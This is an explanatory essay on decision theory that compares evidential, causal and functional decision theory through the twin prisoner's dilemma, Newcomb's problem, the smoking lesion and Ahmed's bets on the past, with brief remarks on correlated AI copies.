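# Correlated decisions without causal influence, and which outcomes a decision should count

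## How can two choices be correlated when neither affects the other?

Correlated decisions are choices that tend to match even though neither affects the other. They are a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. In most everyday problems, only the effects of a choice vary with it, so an agent can ignore the difference between influence and correlation. For more than fifty years, philosophers have studied a small group of problems in which the difference matters.

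The simplest example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma played without communication against an agent who reasons in the same way. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they weigh the same considerations in the same way. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Dollars here stand for utility, the measure of how much an agent values an outcome.

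| What the agent receives | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other agent does. But two agents who reason alike will probably either both cooperate (top left) or both defect (bottom right), and each gets a thousand times as much if both cooperate.

Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs and only one player besides the agent. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the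 predictor has been right 99% of the time.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or decline it, and declining puts a million in the partner's box. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the partner's choice serves as the forecast. Lewis also pointed out that the forecast could come before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no influence on it.

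The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is set in an imaginary world where smoking correlates with a fatal lung cancer but does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with the lesion develop the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can neither observe nor control the lesion. She again has a sure $1,000 available, the value to her of smoking, and her choice again cannot affect the $1,000,000, the value of not dying of cancer. Her choice and the outcome are correlated because the lesion influences both. In Newcomb's problem the correlation comes from a forecast of the agent's choice, and in the twin case it comes from a second run of the same reasoning.

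### Measuring the correlation

An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that he will either pass or fail his exam, and that studying is wasted effort either way, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

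Conditional probability is one way to let the probabilities depend on the act. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of A. This measures how strongly A is evidence for S, and A can be evidence for S without influencing it. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. If every bias seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

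The same arithmetic applies to two players. Suppose 100 pairs of similar but not identical players face the twin prisoner's dilemma and choose as follows.

| Pairs out of 100 | Other cooperates | Other defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Agent defects | 10 | 40 | 50 |

When the agent cooperates, the other agent cooperates with probability 45/50, or 0.9. When the agent defects, that probability is 10/50, or 0.2. The strength of correlation, d, is the probability that the other agent does X given that the first does X, minus the probability given that the first does not. Here d is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Decision*, notes that statisticians call this kind of difference a regression coefficient, the slope of one variable on another when both take only the values 0 and 1.

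With these conditional probabilities, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and defecting has 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000. The gap of $699,000 is d times $1,000,000, minus the $1,000 that defecting adds whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that the agent reasons that her act cannot affect the other player's choice, and uses the overall rate of cooperation, 55%, for both options. Cooperating then has an expected utility of $550,000 and defecting has $551,000, so the calculation now recommends defecting, even though the payoffs and the 100 pairs are the same.

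These two calculations belong to rival theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by the outcomes she should expect given that she performs it, while under causal decision theory (CDT), she judges it by the outcomes she should expect it to cause.

A high rate of agreement does not imply a high d. If two strangers each independently cooperate 90% of the time, they will make the same choice in 82% of cases (0.81 for joint cooperation plus 0.01 for joint defection), but d will be zero. Similarly, if 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts "both" for everybody is right 99% of the time but has no skill. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. If that accuracy is R, then d = 2R − 1, so a 99% predictor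 gives d = 0.98.

Even a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the two calculations disagree. Lewis calculated that expected utility from conditional probabilities favours declining the thousand when the average reliability of the forecast exceeds 0.5005, or equivalently when d exceeds 0.001.

Statements of "similarity" need the same care. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a percentage score for how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would pick the same action. They usually assumed it would defect the rest of the time, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With a score of 60%, the first assumption gives d = 0.6 and the second gives d = 0.2.

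### Where the correlation comes from

The most familiar source of such correlations is a common cause. In 1959 the statistician Ronald Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the idea that one gene variant both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. In Jeffrey's numerical example, 30% of people carry the variant. Of the carriers, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer; of everyone else, 50% smoke and 1% get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate. Across the whole population, however, 9.3% of smokers get cancer and only 2.5% of non-smokers do, even though smoking has no effect on cancer in this example.

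Statisticians call this confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the lesion problem as a set of equations, one for each variable, in which the lesion helps determine both smoking and cancer. Comparing people who smoke with people who don't gives the statistical association. To find the causal effect, one deletes the equation for smoking, sets smoking to "yes" or "no", and recalculates the variables that depend on it. The lesion doesn't depend on smoking, so its value doesn't change.

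In the smoking lesion problem, 99% and 1% are the probabilities of cancer with and without the lesion. The link between smoking and cancer is weaker. The difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers is 0.98 times the difference in their lesion rates, which is not specified in the usual statement of the problem.

Real correlations can also be partly causal and partly non-causal. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) described a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic disposition explains the statistics. Stalnaker added that the causal and non-causal components may reinforce each other, or may cancel out and leave no visible correlation even though the man believes there is an influence.

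Two choices are most strongly correlated when copies of one decision procedure make them. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, imagines a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it far away, both given exactly the same inputs. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Unless one malfunctions, d is 1, because the program and the inputs together determine the output. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, describes a similar case in which a man meets his mirror-image double in a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe. When the man throws a stone, so does the double. Leslie is clear that the man throws only one stone, since the double throws the other.

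Copies can be imperfect. Leslie says a computer replica might fail to match its original 8% of the time, either because its power supply is irregular or because it is a crude replica, and he sees no significant difference between the two for someone deciding what to do. Carlsmith expects a strong correlation to survive small copying errors, or a blue hat on one twin and a red hat on the other. He is less sure about a twin who learns that the other has already chosen, since that could change how she reasons. He also points out that two agents might be highly correlated only when real money is at stake. The relevant d is the one for the choice at hand, and mismatches in trial runs with play money may be a poor guide to it.

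Such correlation already matters in practice for AI systems. Kundu and colleagues note that agents often run on the same underlying language model, and that models from different companies behave alike partly because their training data overlap. Exact copies are still rare because they need the same base model, numerical compression, surrounding software and instructions.

A predictor's model of the agent works somewhat like a copy of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate model of her to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Both will show 7336, even if they differ in design and sit on opposite sides of the globe. But Newcomb's problem doesn't require the predictor to work this way. Neal describes predictors that use only statistical patterns, drawing on an examination of the participant and facts such as her age and the courses she has taken. He argues that such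 a predictor could be built with present technology and be accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, while near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. A statistical predictor seems to me much closer to the lesion than to the twin, since the same background facts influence both the forecast and the choice.

That relationship makes the correlation fragile. If a participant learned that the forecast was based only on her home town, she could work out what the predictor had done, and her choice would then give her no further evidence about what is in the box. Neal therefore requires that nothing the participant knows, including her own first inclination, changes the probability that the forecast is correct given her choice.

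Two agents can also reach the same conclusion independently. Jeffrey discusses an argument by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who compared players in a prisoner's dilemma to bright children doing the same sum in different rooms. Each child can expect the answers to agree before knowing what the answer is. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own. Lewis remarks that partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

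Decision theorists disagree about whether independent discovery differs in kind from a common cause. Jeffrey gives both the same mathematical form, in which a hidden state makes each prisoner likely to answer one way. Once that state is known, one prisoner's answer gives no further information about the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that two systems computing the same function are related by subjunctive dependence, while a lesion and a smoker are not. The value of d cannot settle the dispute, because a gene, a copy, a forecast and a shared proof could all produce the same 100 pairs.

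### How likely, and how much

The strength of the correlation depends on how likely others are to choose as the agent does, not on how much the agent cares about what happens to them or about what happens at other times. Carlsmith's software twin wants money only for itself and doesn't care what its copy wins. It still has a reason to cooperate if it uses conditional probabilities, because cooperating is correlated with receiving a million itself.

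In the reverse case, the other player is a stranger whose choice is independent of the agent's, so d is zero, and the agent values the stranger's dollars as much as her own. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and makes the stranger $1,000,000 better off, whatever the stranger does. She cooperates too, but for a reason unrelated to correlation. Someone who saw only the two acts could not tell the selfish agent facing her twin from the generous agent facing a stranger.

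Other weights apply to time and chance. The discount factor, δ, is how much an outcome one period later counts relative to one now. At δ = 0.9, $1,000 next year counts as $900 today. A branch is one way a chance event could have turned out, and everything that follows. The branch weight, w, is how much an outcome in a branch that did not happen counts relative to one in the branch that did. If a coin lands heads and w is zero, the agent ignores whatever she would have won or lost on tails. An agent can have a perfect twin, with d = 1, and still set both δ and w to zero.

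The weights don't show in the standard Newcomb problem, because Neal stipulates that participants care only about the money they receive in a single episode, not about later forecasts, other participants or the predictor's wealth. In a repeated game, the weights can affect a player's choice. A player who cooperates today so that her partner will cooperate tomorrow is relying on her influence over the partner and on a δ above zero, and she could have the same reason to cooperate even if d were zero.

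## Should a choice be judged by what it causes or by what it indicates?

EDT and CDT start from the same utilities and differ in the probabilities by which they weight them. Write u(A, S) for the utility of doing act A when the world is in state S. In the twin dilemma there are two states: the twin cooperates, or she defects. Under EDT the expected utility of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S),

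where Σ stands for a sum over all the states and P(S | A) is the probability of S given A. Under CDT it is

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S).

CDT's formula works only if the act has no influence on the states. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, follows Lewis in guaranteeing this by defining each state as a complete hypothesis about what depends causally on what. Any influence the act has is then already part of the hypothesis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper instead formulated the theory using the probability that an outcome would follow if the agent did A. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that causal theorists usually hold the past fixed when they evaluate such a conditional. Both versions give the same result in the twins case.

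Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses a watch to illustrate the difference between what a choice causes and what it indicates. Buying a Rolex makes you poorer, even though learning that you own one is evidence that you are rich.

Now let p be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does, and q the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. For EDT,

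V(cooperate) = 1,000,000p
V(defect) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Since d = p − q, cooperating is ahead by 1,000,000d − 1,000, which is positive exactly when d exceeds 0.001. For CDT, let c be the overall probability that the twin cooperates. Then

U(cooperate) = 1,000,000c
U(defect) = 1,000,000c + 1,000.

Defecting comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of d, so an agent who follows CDT defects even against an exact copy, where d = 1. As she becomes surer that she will defect, she becomes surer that her twin will too, so c falls towards zero and both options look worse, but the gap between them stays at $1,000.

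### The argument from dominance

One option dominates another if it gives a better outcome in every state. Defecting dominates cooperating in the twin dilemma, so a causal theorist concludes that one should defect.

The principle needs a restriction, though. The student who saw no point in studying for his exam was also using dominance, although studying affects whether he passes. Causal theorists therefore apply dominance only to states the agent cannot influence, while evidential theorists apply it only to states about which her act gives no evidence. Both restrictions rule out the student's argument, but in the twin dilemma the causal restriction allows dominance and the evidential one doesn't. Dominance therefore can't decide between the theories without a further reason to prefer one restriction.

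Kment describes a related argument for defecting. Suppose the agent could see what her twin had chosen. She would want to defect whichever choice she saw. She therefore already knows what she would do if she were better informed, and it seems sensible to defer to that better-informed self. An evidential theorist can answer that seeing the twin's choice would destroy the correlation, which was her only reason for cooperating. That answer is consistent, but she must then accept that free and accurate information would lead her to an act that she now ranks lower.

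Lewis extends all this from one puzzle to the other by arguing that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the partner's choice as the forecast. His argument depends on the point that nobody has to make a prediction or believe one. The million only has to depend on some process that could have supported a prediction. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The replica could be flesh and blood, a computer program or beads on an abacus, and it could be a poor likeness. The easiest poor likeness to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the partner.

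The two theories disagree only if the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. In terms of d, the condition is d > r. If the smaller prize were half the larger one, d would have to exceed 0.5, and many real partners would fall short. Lewis notes that in those cases defecting is rational on either theory.

If the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, as Lewis argued, then anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis favored taking both boxes and thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". He also thought the equivalence made Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

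### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Similarly, among the 100 pairs of similar players described earlier, cooperators average far more than defectors. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* reports that one-boxers use such results to taunt causal theorists, asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

He replies that the two-boxers never had a chance at the millions, which weren't there when they chose. The 100 pairs show what he means. Among agents whose partners cooperated, cooperators got $1,000,000 and defectors got $1,001,000. Among agents whose partners defected, cooperators got nothing and defectors got $1,000. Defectors did better in both groups, and their average is lower only because fewer of them had cooperative partners.

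Gibbard and Harper concluded that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis found that evidential theorists need not accept this, though he had hoped they would, since a predictor could presumably penalise the followers of any theory. His example is a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice is irrational under EDT. If the agent believes that the million goes with taking one box, then taking one box has the higher V. That makes it rational under EDT, so it can't be the choice he rewards. The same problem arises if the agent believes that the million goes with taking both boxes, or if the two options tie. Such a predictor is therefore possible only if he takes the agent by surprise. An evidential theorist can deny that irrationality ever gets a foreseeable reward of this kind, and Lewis called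 the result a standoff.

Later causal theorists have developed the point about opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but nobody would count that in favour of CDT. Causal theorists have also used the "Why ain't you rich?" argument against EDT. Wells constructs a problem in which he thinks it succeeds, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer. He adds that for almost any two theories, there are cases where each does better on average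 than the other.

So the taunt is weaker than it first looks, but the reply doesn't refute EDT. On this reply, a cooperative partner is part of the agent's luck, like the better menu. An evidential theorist thinks an agent deciding whether to cooperate should consider which kind of partner each act would lead her to expect, so the original disagreement remains.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

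EDT has more trouble with the smoking lesion. In Jeffrey's example, the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers differ by about 0.068, although smoking is harmless. If avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000, the EDT formula puts abstaining ahead by about $67,000. But abstaining wouldn't lower the agent's risk of cancer. She would give up something she enjoys to get good news about her genes.

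Vassend (*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, 2022) calls this verdict irrational and attributes it to a "naive" EDT that takes probabilities straight from population statistics. A more sophisticated EDT uses everything the agent knows, including what she knows about herself. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea into the tickle defence.

According to this argument, the gene variant can influence the agent's choice only through something in her mind, such as a craving (the "tickle"), which she can notice before she decides. Once she has noticed it, her choice gives her no further evidence about her genes, because she has already learned from the craving whatever she could have learned from the choice. Suppose that everyone with the variant feels the craving and nobody else does. An agent who feels it has a 20% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, and an agent who doesn't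 has a 1% chance either way. In both cases d is zero, so EDT also favours smoking by $1,000.

Not every cause produces a craving that one can feel. Eells therefore proposed a more general signal, the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. He argued that a common cause can affect a rational agent's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires, which she can discover by reflection. Jeffrey had a similar idea but emphasized the end of deliberation. He thought that by then the agent has learned from her final preferences nearly everything she could learn from her act.

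Jeffrey applied this to the prisoner's dilemma too. He wrote that a prisoner who knows which option she prefers as deliberation ends knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will know after acting. If he is right, the correlation disappears before she acts, and she defects under both EDT and CDT.

Skyrms found a flaw, which Huttegger describes for Newcomb's problem and which also applies to the twins. Suppose the agent becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher V, and d shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about either act. If she starts undecided, d is large, so she leans towards cooperating. As she grows surer of cooperating, d falls to 0.001, where the two acts have equal V, and she stops there. If d were 4x(1 − x), for instance, where x is her probability of cooperating, she would stop at about 99.975%. Skyrms described such an agent as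 almost sure of the evidential choice but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who began almost certain of defecting would end up defecting.

Huttegger repairs the defence by dropping the link between d and certainty. In his model, the probabilities p and q move closer together as the agent learns about her own inclinations, even if she remains undecided. Once the gap falls below 0.001, as it eventually does, V favours the causal choice, and the agent moves towards that choice from almost any starting point. Huttegger concludes that the theories conflict only if the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

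The tickle defence assumes that the correlation fades during deliberation, and whether it does depends on what the players share. Suppose that two strangers tend to make the same choice because they have similar temperaments. Once one of them knows her own temperament, a last-minute change of mind doesn't come from anything they share, so it gives her no evidence about the other's choice. The tickle defence then works for her, and under EDT she should defect.

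But if exact copies have exactly the same inputs, and one leans towards cooperating and then changes her mind, the other does too. Learning her inclination may make her almost certain that her twin will cooperate, but it doesn't make d = 0, because if she defected after all, she would have to conclude that her twin had defected as well. Stern notes in *The Chances of Choices* that the defence also fails if a predictor forecasts both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow through on it.

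Once a copy has made her final decision, only a malfunction could make her act otherwise. Her malfunction might be independent of her twin's, but by then she has nothing left to decide. A craving for cigarettes comes before deliberation and can inform it, but the copies share the deliberation itself.

Stern discusses a more radical way to remove the correlation. In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that a decision is an intervention, which sets the act independently of its usual causes. The twin is then equally likely to cooperate whichever act the agent chooses, so EDT's formula gives CDT's answer. But someone who knows how often the predictor is right has no reason to think that she is intervening. Defenders can reply that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, which are interventions by definition. Stern adds the condition that every option must have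 an equal chance just before a genuine choice. By that standard a deterministic program never makes a genuine choice, which seems a serious drawback in an account meant to settle how a pair of such programs should choose.

### Betting on the past

The smoking lesion is awkward for EDT because the agent acts on a correlation that she can't use. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has looked for the opposite kind of case, in which an agent seems foolish to ignore a correlation. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, the world was in a state which, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now take Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and so that the past and the laws settle everything she does.

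| What Suzie receives | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this in advance, so under EDT she takes Bet 2. But she can't affect the distant past, so CDT uses the same probability for P, c, whichever bet she takes. Its formula gives 11c − 1 for Bet 1 and 11c − 10 for Bet 2, which puts Bet 1 $9 ahead whatever c is. Under CDT she therefore takes Bet 1, which she is certain to lose, when she could have taken Bet 2, which she is certain to win.

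The payoffs have the same order as in the twin dilemma, with Bet 1 corresponding to defecting and the past to the exact copy. But people react to the two cases quite differently. Plenty of thoughtful people defect against the copy. When Ahmed tried the bets on people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, everyone preferred Bet 2, including the causal theorists, who insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1.

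One reply is that Suzie doesn't choose freely if the past determines what she does, so decision theory doesn't apply to her. Ahmed answers with a version that needs only probabilistic laws, which make it 80% likely that a certain past state matches Suzie's act in the way P did. Her first option now wins $3 or loses $1, and her second wins $1 or loses $3. She can expect to lose 20 cents on the first and gain 20 cents on the second. Yet the first pays $2 more whatever the past was like, so she takes it if she follows CDT. If decision theory doesn't apply to Suzie under such laws, it may not apply to anyone.

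Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* explains why determinism is a problem for causal decision theory. A causal theorist holds fixed whatever the agent can't influence, including the past and the laws of nature. But under determinism, the past and the laws together imply what the agent does, so nobody can hold both fixed and still consider a different act.

If Suzie took the other bet in a deterministic world, either the past or the laws of nature would have to be different. Lewis's standard account changes the laws. It imagines a world with the same past in which a tiny miracle, perhaps one extra neuron firing, changes her act. Bet 1 then looks attractive because it would win $10 in a world where such a miracle occurs. As Ahmed points out, taking it amounts to betting at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail within the next few minutes.

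Several defenders of CDT have therefore attributed the problem to the conditionals and kept the decision theory. The philosopher Cian Dorr argues that if someone had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different. Schwarz observes, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, that CDT with Dorr's conditionals gives the verdicts that Ahmed wants. Kment replies by changing the bet's proposition to the claim that the actual past, combined with whatever the laws may be, determines Bet 2. Dorr's conditionals then hold the truth of this proposition fixed, and Suzie again takes the losing bet.

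Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, suggest either adding impossible worlds to the standard account, so that the laws could still hold if the agent chose differently, or describing the decision problem in terms that continue to refer to the actual world. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen differently.

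Kment goes further and changes the decision theory. He argues that an agent should evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision can't affect. So she should use EDT to the extent that she believes those facts determine her act, and CDT to the extent that she doesn't. Under this rule, Suzie should take Bet 2 because she is certain of determinism. Likewise, an agent who is certain that her circumstances determine her choice should use EDT and cooperate with her twin.

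Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* turns Ahmed's examples into a dilemma. Suppose you are confident of a deterministic theory D, and you can endorse it by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. It seems right to raise your hand. Now suppose the same two acts are the options in a Newcomb problem, and the million depends on whether the initial conditions of the universe, according to D, lead to your raising your hand. A causal theorist keeps her hand down and collects the extra thousand. Elga proved that no single set of probabilities supports both raising her hand in the first case and keeping it down in the second, if she gives no weight to inconsistent combinations of theory, past and act.

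Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it shows CDT is inconsistent, because the agent's probabilities change during deliberation. In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and are 75% sure that a reliable predictor expects you to stay there tonight. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expects you to stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if she expects you to go there. The expected value of staying is $7.50, and that of going is $3.75. As you lean towards staying, you become more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better.

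A different predictor offers you a Newcomb problem with the same two destinations. There is $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. You go to Secaucus, and on the way you become surer that she expected you to go. You started with the same probabilities in both problems and reasoned causally in both, but you ended with different ones. Elga's proof rules out making both choices with the same final probabilities, but CDT doesn't require you to do that.

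This is a good answer to Elga, but it doesn't seem to help with Suzie's case. Bet 1 is worth $9 more to her than Bet 2 at every value of c, so under CDT she takes Bet 1 however her confidence shifts during deliberation. To get her to take Bet 2, a causal theorist has to revise the conditionals, as Williamson, Sandgren and Gallow do, or move partway to EDT, as Kment does.

### Reaching cooperation by causal reasoning

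Other philosophers accept that only causes matter but argue that the usual account of Newcomb's problem leaves out a cause. Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he explains that he came to find the causal theorist's reply to "why ain'cha rich?" self-pitying, and to think that something must be wrong with a conception of rationality that leaves people complaining when others get the rewards.

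Spohn separates the act from the decision state, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs, desires and intention that produces the act. A standard causal graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the act to the payoff and another from the prediction to the payoff. Nothing connects the act to the prediction, so taking both boxes is best. Spohn calls a graph *reflexive* if it also contains the agent's own decision state. Eells had drawn one in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the decision state and the prediction. An agent who knows her decision state then learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, and she still takes both boxes. Spohn's proposal is that the decision state is itself the common cause:

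decision state → act
decision state → prediction

If an agent's resolve to take one box leads the predictor to fill it, then she has an ordinary causal reason to form that resolve. When she reaches the boxes, she does what she had already decided, and no influence runs backwards in time. The act and the prediction look directly connected only if one leaves the decision state out of the causal graph.

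The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the idea. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner shows at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink it. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, and because you can foresee this, you can't form the intention at midnight. Spohn's answer is to decide before midnight and not reopen the question. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

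Spohn doesn't want to recommend giving up smoking in the ordinary gene story, where the gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. He changes the story so that the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Then a person has a causal reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. This distinguishes his theory from EDT, under which any correlation could matter.

Spohn admits that timing is the weak point of his account. In Newcomb's problem, people normally start to deliberate once they are in front of the boxes, long after the prediction. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this by reflecting, much as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. Poellinger, in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also uses causal graphs to arrive at one box, but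 adds non-causal knowledge to them to stay closer to the original story. The twin dilemma is harder for Spohn's graph. A predictor might observe the agent's settled character, but her decision state has no effect on a twin in another room. Her maker or her upbringing may have shaped them both, as in the graph that Eells drew, where causal reasoning recommends defecting. Spohn developed a separate concept, the dependency equilibrium, for games between two such agents.

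A different causal argument starts from uncertainty about who is choosing. A predictor might make its forecast by running a simulation of the agent, and the simulated agent would also believe that she was standing in front of two boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what follows if the agent thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is ahead by

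0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She needs far less than an even chance of being simulated. With these payoffs, anything above 1 in 1,001 is enough.

A less accurate predictor makes the probabilities harder to assign. To model one that is right 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues have it toss a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs the simulation. Some philosophers say an agent facing the boxes has a 1/4 chance of being simulated, because finding herself there gives her no evidence about the coin. Others say 1/3, because tails produces two such agents and heads only one. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff on either answer, by about $249,000 and $333,000 respectively.

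The method can also represent other people, even when nobody runs a simulation. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice and doesn't remember the first choice when making the second. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea for each choice and followed the majority five times out of six. That would make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. When probabilities are assigned this way, CDT always permits the policy that looked best beforehand. This result requires the other party's behaviour to vary smoothly with p. If it can jump suddenly, in some cases no reasonable view about who one might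 be gives the same result.

Spohn holds that a single decision influences both the act and the prediction. The same is true in functional decision theory, in a looser sense of "influence", and agents who follow it also take one box and cooperate with their twins. An agent who may be simulated influences only one of the two, the act if she is real and the prediction if she is simulated. The argument therefore depends on what she values as well as what she believes. The $499,500 includes a million dollars that goes to the real agent, so a simulated agent has to care about the real one's winnings. Likewise, Dorothea has to want the best for Dorothea even if she herself is a process in Theodora's head. The argument gives two exact copies no reason to cooperate if each wants money only for herself, whichever copy she turns out to be, because each still gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other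 does.

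## What is subjunctive dependence, and does it settle the matter?

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives two selfish copies a reason to cooperate by changing what an agent thinks she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. If both copies compute that function, its output determines what both do.

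When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. For example, if two calculators work out 6288 + 1048, both displays depend on the sum. Either calculator could be faulty, so someone who reads 7336 on one can be almost certain, but not completely, that the other shows 7336 too.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. Her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. Now suppose that the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink, so the match in colour is merely statistical. Barnett holds in *What decision theory provides the best procedure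 for identifying the best action* that every causal dependence is subjunctive and every subjunctive dependence is evidential, but that some subjunctive dependences aren't causal and some evidential ones aren't subjunctive. FDT therefore counts more correlations than CDT and fewer than EDT.

The smoking lesion is less like the pink calculators than this suggests, since the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares still class the link between smoking and cancer as merely statistical, because a predictor works out what the agent will decide and acts on the answer, while a cancer does not.

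### The formula and three verdicts

Write f for the agent's decision function, given her beliefs and whatever she has observed. Under FDT the expected utility of an act is

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(f = A)) × u(A, S).

The expression do(f = A) means setting f to A and recalculating only what depends on it, as statisticians do with smoking to isolate its causal effect. A CDT agent performs this operation on her physical act, while an FDT agent performs it on the output of f. An EDT agent uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which keeps every correlation.

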